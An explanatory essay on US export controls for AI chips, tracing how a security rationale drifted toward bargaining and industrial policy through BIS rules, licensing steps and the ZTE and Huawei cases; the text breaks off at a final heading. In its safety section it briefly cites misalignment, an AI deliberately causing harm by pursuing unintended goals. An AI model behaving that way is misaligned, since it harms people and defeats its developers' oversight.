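# Mission creep in AI chip export controls: from security rationale to bargaining and industrial policy

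## AI chips and how the United States controls their export

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave its territory and who may receive them. Most disputes concern dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. In October 2022 the United States began to apply such controls to AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models, to keep the best of them out of China. The stated reason was national security. Within three years the US government was also bargaining over these controls in trade talks and asking chip companies for a share of their revenue in return for export licences. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this change as mission creep, the use of a power for purposes other than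 those that justified it, without a fresh justification. Whether the charge is fair depends a good deal on how chips reach their buyers and where US officials can stop them.

### The supply chain and its chokepoints

Training or running an AI model mostly involves doing a huge number of multiplications and additions. An ordinary processor does a few of these at a time, while an AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 does many thousands. The chip reads its numbers from high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked beside the processor. Developers of the largest models link thousands of such chips in one data centre.

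Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the H100, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures it. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. It prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands builds. AMD sells competing chips, and Google and Amazon design their own, but these designers also rely mainly on TSMC and therefore on ASML. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Competition is therefore weakest early in the supply chain, where a newcomer would need many years to catch up. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces dual-use export controls, treats foundry capacity as scarce. Under its rule in the Federal Register (2026), an exporter of certain chips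 to China must certify that making them will not take foundry capacity away from American customers.

A place in a supply chain with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, and the standard account of why chokepoints matter to states is *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019). Earlier writers on globalisation had mostly expected economic networks to spread power out, since everyone in them depends on everyone else. Farrell and Newman argue that these networks tend to concentrate power. New participants connect to whoever already has the most connections, because that is where the service is cheapest or the experience deepest, and a few heavily connected hubs emerge, even if nobody planned them for political ends. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect).

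A state can use a hub only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions capable of doing so. The two main cases differ in the institutions available. SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative for financial messaging, grew from about 500 firms in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions by 2016. Through it, the United States and its allies could both collect information and exclude an adversary, so long as they agreed. On the internet, American agencies could make companies hand over information but had no comparable institution for shutting another state out.

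Farrell and Newman did not test their theory on chips. They mention supply chains as an area where anecdotal evidence supported it, and they exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers. Advanced chips fit the theory better than most goods because their suppliers are few and hard to replace. Jurisdiction complicates the fit. Nvidia is American, TSMC is Taiwanese and ASML is Dutch, and the theory implies that states have to act together when hubs lie in several countries. The United States has persuaded allies to join some of its controls and has also extended its own law to cover goods made abroad. It already had the domestic institution that the theory requires, BIS.

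### One shipment, from classification to decision

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises BIS to keep a list of controlled items and to require licences for exports, for re-exports from one foreign country to another, and for transfers within a foreign country. BIS can change its rules without the advance notice and public comment required of most US agencies, and the changes are largely exempt from court review.

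Suppose that in December 2026 an American company wants to send a few thousand Nvidia H200 chips to a data centre operator in Shanghai. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The exporter begins by classifying the item, and for AI chips this turns on total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

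The factor of two reflects that a multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition. Multiplying by bit length corrects for precision, since a chip can perform far more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. An H200 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Since October 2023, the strictest entry on the control list has covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. An exporter unsure of a chip's classification can ask BIS, which is supposed to answer within 14 days.

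Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the buyer, the destination and the use. Exports to China require one. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 exporters needed licences for about 40 countries, and for any company that had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. BIS has since added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for buyers headquartered in the United States. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, except for deals that involve only preapproved entities.

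Licensing no longer depends only on where a chip is sent, because a customer can rent computing power over a network without receiving a chip. Under the same November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a licence for chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide companies from the embargoed countries or Macau with more than 12 million TPP in total. That limit equals about 760 H200s at 15,800 TPP each, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. The limit can apply to one site or to several linked ones. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre that first serves permitted customers and later turns to Chinese ones can need authorisation at that point, even though the chips have not moved.

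For the Shanghai shipment the exporter then has to assemble a file. Since 15 January 2026, according to the Federal Register, BIS has asked the applicant to certify, among other things, that:

- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- American orders will suffer no delay;
- the buyer will screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access;
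- an independent laboratory in the United States will check the chips' performance before they leave.

The applicant must also name any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

Applicants who make these certifications get a more favourable standard of review. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts, without a presumption either way. The January 2026 rule moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that they go from the United States to users in China or Macau. The H200 qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X, whose TPP by the same arithmetic is about 20,900. The presumption of denial would still apply to H200s shipped to Shanghai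 from a warehouse in Singapore.

BIS expected the change to case-by-case review to add about 100 applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect a refusal. Case-by-case review also gives the government something to offer, because it can attach terms to a discretionary approval, whereas a near-certain refusal leaves little to negotiate over.

BIS's *Part 750*, the chapter of the export regulations on licensing, sets the timetable for reviewing applications. BIS has nine days from registration to check an application and either decide it or refer it to other departments. Defense, Energy and State may review any application, and each has its own concerns, which for Defense are mainly national security and regional stability. They have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite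 the law and the regulation it relies on. If a department sends no reasoned recommendation in time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

When the departments disagree, the case climbs:

| Stage | Who decides | Time for the decision | Time to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Its chair, after hearing the departments' views | 14 days | 5 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 days | 5 days |
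| Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Secretary of Commerce | Majority vote | 11 days | 5 days |
| President | The President | none given | none |

Together with the initial 9 and 30 days, the steps before the President add up to 90 days, the limit for BIS to resolve an application or refer it to the President. Reviews can last longer because the clock stops while officials check the buyer, seek assurances from a foreign government or, with the applicant's agreement, negotiate conditions. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, 56 percent of respondents reported average review times above 180 days, and a third reported waits of more than 300 days. These companies want faster licences and may overstate the delays, but the gap between the reported times and 90 days is too large for that to be the only explanation.

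An approved licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, subject to any conditions, and BIS can revoke it without notice. If the applicant made a false statement to get it, the licence is void from the day of issue. If BIS intends to refuse an application, it writes to the applicant within five days of that decision, giving its reasons and any changes that would lead it to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final on the 45th day after the letter, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal.

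### Named companies, foreign factories and letters

BIS restricts some buyers by name through its Entity List, which covers organisations to which exporters may not send specified items without a licence. The first Trump administration added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, saying that it was diverting American technology to Iran. CSIS counts an average of 10 Chinese companies added each year from 2014 to 2018 and 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Many of the additions were for helping Russia get around export controls, so the totals reflect more than the chip controls.

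The foreign direct product rule is meant to stop listed companies from avoiding US controls by ordering chips from foundries abroad, such as those in Taiwan. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad falls under US export law when it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or when the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. Chip factories everywhere use American tools and design software, so the rule applies very widely. Separate versions cover particular products, destinations and companies. BIS published the Entity List version in May 2020, and Huawei was its first target. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a later case in which BIS listed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, so foundries needed a licence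 to send them finished chips.

The rule also lets Washington press allies. According to CSIS, BIS claimed authority over ASML's Dutch lithography machines until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls. Farrell and Newman's theory allows for cooperation between states that share control of the hubs, and in this case the Dutch cooperated under some pressure.

BIS can also require a company to get a licence for a particular export without publishing a rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter. These letters are meant as narrow stopgaps for risks that the published rules have missed. In 2025 the US government used them to restrict sales to China of chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics. *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*, published in the law and security policy journal Just Security, points out that ethane is widely available from other suppliers and has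 no close link to military production. BIS can send and withdraw such letters quickly, and it withdrew these within weeks, after talks with China.

Other parts of the government sometimes write BIS's rules. BIS (2026) described the November 2026 rule on remote access as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### Main turns, October 2022 to December 2026

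- **7 October 2022:** BIS releases the first controls on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, aimed at China.
- **17 October 2023:** BIS revises the chip controls and adds Chinese chip developers to the Entity List.
- **2 December 2024:** BIS adds new foreign direct product rules and controls on high-bandwidth memory.
- **15 January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorts countries into tiers.
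- **April 2025:** The United States raises tariffs sharply; China restricts exports of several rare earths.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule and issues a warning about Huawei's Ascend AI chips.
- **June 2025:** After talks in London, the United States agrees to lift its new controls on design software and ethane, and China agrees to resume licensing rare earths.
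- **July and August 2025:** The US government says that it will allow sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, then that Nvidia and AMD must pay it 15 percent of the revenue from such sales.
- **29 September 2025:** BIS extends the Entity List's restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies (the "affiliates rule").
- **9 October 2025:** China announces rare-earth controls that also apply outside its territory.
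- **End of October 2025:** After talks in Busan, the two governments agree to suspend these measures for one year.
- **15 January 2026:** BIS moves the H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review for China.
- **19 November 2026:** The rule on remote access takes effect and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.
- **December 2026:** BIS is taking public comments on the November rule, with a deadline of 19 January 2027.

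## The reasons first given for the chip controls

BIS gave its reasons for the first chip controls in the rule itself. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to:

- improve the calculations behind weapons design and testing, including for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles;
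- make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate;
- improve autonomous military systems, such as those for radar, signals intelligence and jamming;
- monitor and track its own citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

Soldiers, weapons designers and police do these things, but BIS required a licence for the covered chips for any Chinese buyer and presumed denial for most applications. The main exception was for chipmaking equipment going to plants in China owned by companies from the United States or certain partner countries.

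BIS explained this breadth by pointing to military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers between the defence industry and civilian research and business. Older controls generally applied only when an exporter knew that a sale would contribute to a forbidden use. BIS argued that under military-civil fusion exporters often cannot know this, so officials must either accept that some chips will reach the armed forces or restrict sales to everyone. It chose the latter. It expected the licence requirement for the chips to bring about 1,600 applications a year, and a separate requirement for goods going to Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip plants to bring five.

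BIS also restricted chipmaking machines, on the ground that China's ability to make advanced chips at home would be contrary to American interests. It extended US authority over foreign-made goods bound for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. One was the National University of Defense Technology, whose Tianhe-2 supercomputer BIS had linked in 2015 to nuclear weapons work. Others, such as SenseTime and Megvii, were commercial AI companies best known for facial recognition.

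### From weapons to a national lead

Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described a larger aim. He said the United States had long used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, in a speech to a technology summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project).

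On a sliding scale, the export-control threshold rises as chips improve, and today's best chip eventually becomes an ordinary export. If the threshold stays fixed, the gap between the chips American and Chinese buyers can get widens with each new generation. BIS's thresholds rise only if the agency revises them.

Five days after BIS released the rule, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the Biden-Harris Administration's National Security Strategy*, Sullivan (2022) called the approach "small yard, high fence", a phrase that think tanks had used for years. It means restricting only a few technologies, but severely. He said chokepoints for foundational technologies "have to be inside that yard". He also said the restrictions rested on "straightforward national security concerns" and listed much the same military uses as BIS, along with mass surveillance. The formula limits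 how many technologies the government controls, but not how many buyers lose access to them.

The rule and the two speeches contain three goals that call for different controls:

| Goal | Whom the controls have to reach | When they have done enough |
|---|---|---|
| Deny military users | Armed forces, weapons laboratories, security agencies and anyone who supplies them | When those users cannot get the chips |
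| Slow a rival's whole AI sector | Every AI developer and chipmaker in the country | When the sector has fallen too far behind to threaten the military balance |
| Preserve a national lead | Every serious competitor | At no fixed point, since a lead can always grow |

Suppose a Chinese online retailer with no known military customers wants a thousand Nvidia chips to recommend products to shoppers. An official who wants only to keep chips from military users would approve the sale if she could trust the retailer not to pass them on. An official who wants to slow China's whole AI sector would refuse. An official who wants to preserve the American lead could justify either decision, depending on whether the chips would help Chinese developers more than the revenue would help Nvidia, and on whether a refusal would send the retailer to a Chinese supplier.

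BIS presented the second goal as a means to the first. It wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI "for uses that are contrary to" American security and foreign policy interests, and it restricted the whole sector because users were hard to tell apart. Sullivan's goal of keeping a lead fits this reasoning less neatly, because a country can also extend its lead by building up its own industry. In the September speech, Sullivan described export controls and the CHIPS Act, which put $52 billion into American semiconductor manufacturing and research, as parts of one strategy. He added that the controls imposed on Russia that year had shown export controls to be "more than just a preventative tool", since they could also impose costs on adversaries. He did not propose trading chip controls for concessions, but imposing costs is closer to leverage than keeping chips out of missiles is. How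 far the controls later drifted depends a good deal on which of these goals is treated as the original one.

### Wider coverage in 2023 and 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to Macau in January 2023, citing the risk that goods sent there would move on to mainland China. That October, a larger revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), required licences for exports to many more countries, mainly ones that US rules single out over national security, missile proliferation or an arms embargo. BIS presumed approval for most of the added destinations, but denial for Macau and the embargoed countries. The licence requirement now also depended on where a buyer's parent company had its headquarters, which made it harder for Chinese companies to get chips through subsidiaries abroad.

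BIS also introduced total processing performance (TPP) to measure chip performance, after companies complained that the original measure counted "operations" without defining them. BIS cited the same harms as before but gave more weight to AI models. It argued that models trained on advanced chips could themselves improve the design and use of weapons, and that China was seeking them to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

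In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. Chinese companies need this memory to build their own alternatives to Nvidia's products, so the control does more to slow a whole sector than to keep finished chips from a particular army unit.

In the 2023 rule, BIS replied to a public commenter who said that China's weapons mostly use older chips, which Chinese factories can make. BIS conceded that this might be true of certain systems but answered that hypersonic missiles, and the supercomputers used to design advanced weapons, depend on advanced chips. That is a good reason to keep such chips from weapons laboratories, but it justifies refusing sales to an online retailer only if officials cannot tell the retailer from a weapons laboratory, or if they believe that a strong civilian AI sector is itself a military threat.

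Another commenter feared that China would respond by flooding the world market with cheap older chips. BIS replied that such concerns were "outside of BIS's authorities" and belonged in other forums. In 2023, at least, BIS distinguished between export controls and trade policy.

### The charge of economic containment

Critics in China did not accept that distinction. In a signed opinion piece for CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, Lamb (2022) attributed an ideological "Cold War mentality" to the US National Security Strategy of October 2022. The Chinese government has made a similar complaint, calling the controls a "technology blockade". Sullivan (2023) rejected that phrase in April 2023, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*. He said American controls were "narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance" and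 that trade between the two countries had set a record the year before.

The critics can cite American officials' own words. Sullivan announced the aim of the largest possible lead before BIS published its list of military harms. In April 2023 he defended the controls in a speech about industrial strategy, in which he complained that the United States made only about 10 percent of the world's semiconductors. When a commenter quoted the remark about the lead, BIS replied that the October 2022 controls were consistent with Sullivan's policy. Elsewhere in its replies, it wrote that the most effective policy both restricts key technologies and promotes American and allied leadership.

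There are two reasons to doubt that security was a pretext for helping American business. Protectionist measures usually shield companies from foreign competition at home, but these controls took customers away from American companies. One commenter told BIS that sales in China paid for the research that kept those companies ahead. BIS replied that the controls "were not implemented as protective trade measures". The military concern also came before the industrial strategy, as the 2015 listing of the university behind Tianhe-2 shows.

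It is easier to show that the controls were meant to contain China than that security was a pretext for them. The 2022 rule did restrict China's civilian AI companies, but an official who sincerely believes that AI will decide the military balance has a security reason to hold back a rival's civilian industry. To show pretext, a critic would need evidence that officials would have imposed the controls without any military worry, and neither the rules nor Sullivan's speeches provide it. Officials did, however, describe a broad policy in narrow terms. The phrases "as large of a lead as possible" and "narrowly focused" can both be accurate only if advanced AI chips tilt the military balance whoever buys them, which officials assumed more often than they argued for.

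### The safety rationale

Researchers concerned with AI safety have made a separate case for governing AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) was written by 19 researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities and institutes, who do not all agree on every point. The paper discusses dangers including AI-assisted biological weapons and misalignment, in which an AI system deliberately causes harm because it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It warns that such risks could, in the worst case, lead to human extinction. An American company could cause these harms as easily as a Chinese one.

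The argument for controlling an input rather than the finished product is that trained models spread easily. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but running one copy takes far fewer, and a thief or a careless developer can pass copies to anyone. Rules that apply only once a model is in use may therefore come too late. Regulators have to act earlier, on something developers need for training: data, algorithms, skilled people or computing power.

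Sastry and colleagues favour computing power as a target for AI governance because of four properties. It is detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a large building, although satellite images of the building do not show what the chips are doing. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, while anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their performance, which they cannot do with talent. Its supply chain is also concentrated in a few companies.

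Export controls on China rely on the same properties, and up to a point the two rationales support the same measures. Both include the danger of AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, and both justify stopping smuggling. Someone worried only about safety could welcome the October 2022 rule because it left fewer developers able to train the most powerful models. BIS came close to safety language once, in 2023, when it agreed with a commenter who warned that unmonitored AI and supercomputers could threaten the whole world. The commenter's main concern, however, was military use.

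The rationales begin to differ on who should be restricted. In October 2023, less than two weeks after BIS revised the chip controls, President Biden signed an executive order requiring American companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. The order put duties on the companies whose lead the export controls were meant to protect. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

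They also differ over speed. Sastry and colleagues discuss, without endorsing it, a government reserve that would buy advanced chips and release them gradually, slowing AI development everywhere while safety research caught up. A government that wants the largest possible lead has no reason to slow its own companies. Sastry and colleagues also consider a joint international AI project that could include rivals, and they warn that any body with so much control over computing power could abuse it. They recommend reserving such controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate, and reviewing them at least once a year.

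Small models are a problem for both rationales. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on computing power would not reliably restrict dangerous models of this size, and say that specialised military AI probably needs other policies. If they are right, chip controls are better at slowing the largest general-purpose developers than at keeping AI out of particular weapons, the first goal in the 2022 rule.

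The rationales diverge most over how to judge a separate Chinese chip supply chain. Sastry and colleagues point out that denying chips to China gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to build one without American involvement. A separate chain would weaken anyone's ability to govern AI through computing power. If the Chinese chain were slow and expensive for many years, a government seeking a national lead could still consider the policy a success. Someone who wants to be able to stop a dangerous training run anywhere would consider the same result a loss, because outsiders would have no chokepoint left to use.

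## What counts as mission creep, and how to test for it

Mission creep began as a military term in the early 1990s. *The Problem of Mission Creep* (Kvernbekk, Bøe-Hansen and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the tendency of military operations to broaden beyond their original scope without anyone intending it. One of its examples is Afghanistan. A US-led coalition went there in 2001 to attack al-Qaeda, and by 2008 the participating countries aimed to build a prosperous democracy. Governments made most of that change, but drift can also start with soldiers on the ground, as when a convoy stops to treat a sick child although its orders don't cover medical aid.

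A related term, "function creep", has a more exact definition. Critics use it when, for example, an employer starts using a door-entry system to track attendance. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year used the term and that nobody had analysed it. He defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The proper activity is what the system is supposed to do. The change is transformative because it is a change of kind, and imperceptible because each step looks like a little more of the same. People can contest it because nobody held the debate that a change of kind deserves. Koops adds that calling something function creep is both an accusation and a request for that debate.

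His definition needs adjusting for export controls, which are legal powers rather than data systems. The changes to the chip controls were also not imperceptible, since the US government publicly announced its 15 percent share of chip revenue. The lack of debate in his definition still applies, so a new use of an export control counts as mission creep only if officials give no fresh justification. A fresh justification gives public reasons for using this particular power for the new purpose to people who could object, such as Congress, affected companies or allies. Announcing a deal does not meet that standard.

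The definition also needs a baseline, which someone has to choose. Kornweitz objects in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that repurposing is normal for data systems, and that talk of creep hides the question of who decided the proper purpose. He notes that European data protection law forbids using personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which it was collected, but that broad national security mandates often override this rule. Choosing a baseline is also difficult for chips, because a refusal that goes too far under one of the goals officials described in 2022 can be what another requires. The fairest baseline is the reasons officials published when they imposed a control, because everyone else had a chance to examine them.

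### Three things that resemble mission creep

A control can cover far more goods or buyers and still serve its original purpose. In 2023, for example, BIS closed a gap in the existing policy by extending the chip controls to Macau to stop chips from moving on to mainland China. Mission creep can occur without any expansion if officials start charging for licences they used to grant or refuse on security grounds alone.

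A harder case arises when a policy's purpose changes but its label does not. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of AI in American welfare offices, argues that "function creep" describes only outward growth and misses this kind of shift. Because "national security" is a broad label, officials could keep using it while their aim moved from keeping chips out of weapons laboratories to preserving a commercial lead. That counts as mission creep if the reasons they first gave would not support the new aim.

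Pretext differs from mission creep in that the stated rationale was insincere from the start and the purpose never changed. Later bargaining cannot prove pretext, because one government can impose a control sincerely and a later one can bargain it away.

Open issue linkage, or openly tying one subject to another in a deal, need not be creep either. According to Just Security, the American controls on Russia in 2022 covered Gucci and Versace bags to impose economic pain on the Russian elite. Handbags have no military use, and officials did not need to claim one. When a statute permits controls for a foreign policy purpose and officials state that purpose, critics can call the policy unwise, but they cannot fairly call it creep. CSIS writes that ECRA and earlier laws limit controls to genuine national security concerns and specific foreign policy objectives, such as protecting human rights.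 How much bargaining fits within those objectives is a question of law.

### Exchange, fit and constancy

Three questions help to tell mission creep from these other cases:

- Exchange: would the government lift the control for a concession that does nothing to reduce the risk?
- Fit: does the control cover the goods and buyers that pose the risk, and leave the rest alone?
- Constancy: does the control change when the risk changes, or when the politics does?

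The exchange test is based on the idea that an unrelated concession does not reduce the danger a control is meant to prevent. It is hard to apply because it depends on what a government would do, which outsiders mostly have to infer from timing and from statements by people with an interest in the answer. When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 in July 2025, observers took it for a concession in return for rare earths, but Chinese officials denied having asked for it. Even a proven exchange shows only that officials were later willing to trade the control, not why they imposed it. The concession may also have security value. American defence manufacturers need Chinese rare earths, so an official who cared only about security might accept a little more risk from chips to avoid a shortage.

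Fit is easier to observe. The 2025 controls on ethane, for instance, clearly fail this test. But officials can have honest reasons for a poor fit, such as the one BIS gave in 2022 for covering every Chinese buyer. Outsiders may also lack the intelligence officials used to draw the boundary. Nor does a good fit prove that the motive was security, since a control aimed precisely at a dangerous company may also please that company's American competitors.

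The test for constancy can use a standard from CSIS, which writes that officials historically adjusted controls only when an adversary's behaviour changed, when new technology reduced the risk, or when new threats emerged. Applying this standard requires evidence about the risk from outside the policy itself. The standard also cannot separate politics from honest disagreement, because a new president may judge the danger differently from the same facts. A control that never changes can fail the test too. Just Security points to old entries on the control list, including some civil nuclear items and machine tools, that may no longer warrant control. Keeping them is more likely neglect than mission creep.

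The three tests can show whether the government uses a control in the way its stated purpose requires. They do not reveal motive, because the officials who review a licence application can support the same decision for different reasons.

### ZTE: a ban lifted during trade talks

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, settled with the US government in March 2017 after supplying equipment to Iran and North Korea in breach of American export law. It paid $892 million (Thompson Hine, 2018) and accepted a suspended seven-year ban on receiving American exports. In February 2018 US officials asked about the employees ZTE claimed to have disciplined, and the company's reply showed that its earlier statements had been false (*ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement*). BIS activated the ban on 15 April. ZTE used Qualcomm's chips and sold phones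 with Google's Android system, so the ban could have crippled the company, according to Nextgov's *U.S. reverses ZTE ban* (2018).

In May, President Trump tweeted that he planned to help because "too many jobs in China" would otherwise disappear, CFO reported. Techyes quotes him as calling the new arrangement "reflective of the larger trade deal we are negotiating with China" and of his relationship with President Xi. His trade adviser, Peter Navarro, said Trump had agreed to lift the ban as a personal favour to Xi, according to The Express Tribune.

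A settlement signed on 8 June required ZTE to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow against further violations, and pay for compliance staff chosen by the US government. Thompson Hine reported that ZTE also had to replace its board and senior leadership. BIS ended the ban on 13 July, 89 days after imposing it.

The exchange test gives a mixed result. New managers, outside compliance staff and money at stake all make another illegal shipment less likely, so the written terms were related to the risk. Agencies also commonly settle penalties, and this ban was a penalty. But the reasons Trump and Navarro gave for reopening the case were jobs in China and goodwill in trade talks, which had nothing to do with Iran or North Korea and do not make a company more honest. The evidence that China gave something specific in return is weaker, and Navarro called the decision a "favour".

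The ban does well on fit. It applied to the company that had broken the rules, for a period the company had accepted in advance. It also covered phone parts that would never have gone to Iran, which is reasonable for a penalty meant to hurt the company.

The case looks worst on constancy. In April the Commerce Department had concluded that ZTE was "incapable of being, or unwilling to be" a trustworthy recipient of American technology. Trump promised to help the following month, before ZTE had replaced its board, so the policy changed before the risk did. The department presented the outcome purely as enforcement. In *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion* (2018), it described the penalties and compliance measures as the toughest ever imposed in such a case. Members of both parties in Congress were unconvinced and supported legislation to reinstate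 the ban, according to *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE*.

BIS imposed the ban for its proper purpose, but Trump's intervention to lift it meets the definition of mission creep. He and his adviser tied the intervention to trade and diplomacy, while the department justified it only as enforcement. The case is also evidence against CSIS's claim that export controls were historically "never treated as bargaining chips" and that this began to change under President Biden.

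### Huawei: one control, several reasons

When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, it cited Iran as the reason. Officials later relied on a different reason, the risk that Chinese intelligence services could put backdoors into the telecoms networks Huawei builds around the world. Just Security notes that both reasons concern national security, but that the later restrictions did much more damage to Huawei's global business.

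How well the control fits depends on the reason for it. The link is direct in the Iran case, since Huawei cannot pass on technology it never receives. The control addresses backdoors only indirectly, by making Huawei's equipment worse or scarcer so that fewer foreign operators install it. Networks that already use the equipment are no safer. Restricting purchases of Huawei equipment would address that danger more directly.

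The constancy test is inconclusive here. BIS tightened the controls in 2020 as the emphasis moved from Iran to backdoors, which could mean either that officials had learned more about the danger or that they were looking for a stronger reason to continue a policy they already wanted.

As for exchange, Trump said soon after the listing that Huawei might become part of a trade deal with China. A trade deal would not remove a backdoor, so the remark suggests that he, at least, would have considered easing the restrictions in return for an unrelated concession. But a president's remark is weak evidence of what his government will do, and Huawei stayed on the list while the next major change tightened the restrictions. Huawei is a weaker example of mission creep than ZTE, because officials argued publicly for the new reason and it was still a security reason.

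### Control, promotion and leverage

In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, divided the goals that chip policy can serve into control, diffusion and leverage. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), also from Carnegie, replaces diffusion with promotion.

Supporters of control want to keep the most powerful AI systems, and the chips behind them, within a small group of close allies. Many expect dramatic advances within a few years, so they think even a short delay for rivals would matter. Some also fear a race among many countries would leave developers less time for safety testing. Supporters of promotion want American technology to spread quickly, before customers settle on Chinese suppliers. They tend to think AI will change economies over decades, as electricity did, and they point out that Britain's old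 export controls on textile machinery mainly drove customers away from British companies. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* treats promotion as a separate pillar of American strategy, alongside building the domestic AI industry and restricting China's access.

Leverage means trading access to chips for concessions. According to the Carnegie Endowment, some advocates would ask only for AI-related commitments, such as reporting accidents or protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Others would also ask for military bases, votes at the United Nations or smaller trade deficits. Whether leverage fits a security rationale therefore depends on what the government asks for.

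A hypothetical data centre company, in a country on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, wants 10,000 AI chips. BIS refuses a licence because it fears that Chinese intelligence could use the Huawei equipment in the company's network to steal models. If the company offers to remove all of that equipment and BIS then approves the sale, BIS has obtained a concession without relaxing its standard, because the reason for refusing has gone. If instead the equipment stays and the country's government offers to buy more American soybeans, which Carnegie uses as an example of a poor trade for advanced chips, approval means that officials have accepted a security risk they had previously refused in exchange for soybean purchases.

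The two offers differ in whether they would matter to the risk assessment without a bargain. If the company had removed the equipment on its own initiative before applying, BIS would have had the same reason to approve, but the assessment would not have changed if the country had bought the soybeans on its own initiative. Officials can apply the same test to less obvious concessions. Removing Huawei equipment from the country's mobile phone network, far from the data centre, might reduce Chinese influence but would do little to protect these chips. A promise to stop investing in Chinese AI companies would not protect the chips either, though it would help if the control were meant to slow China's whole AI sector.

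Something like the first offer happened when G42, an Emirati AI company, reportedly removed its Huawei technology and sold its stakes in Chinese firms while Microsoft was waiting for licences for their partnership. If an American supplier wins the contract to replace such equipment, one licence serves control, promotion and leverage at once. Under the exchange test, the concession would still count as related to the risk, even if some of the officials who negotiated it cared mainly about the contract.

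## Earlier cases: CoCom, encryption and satellites

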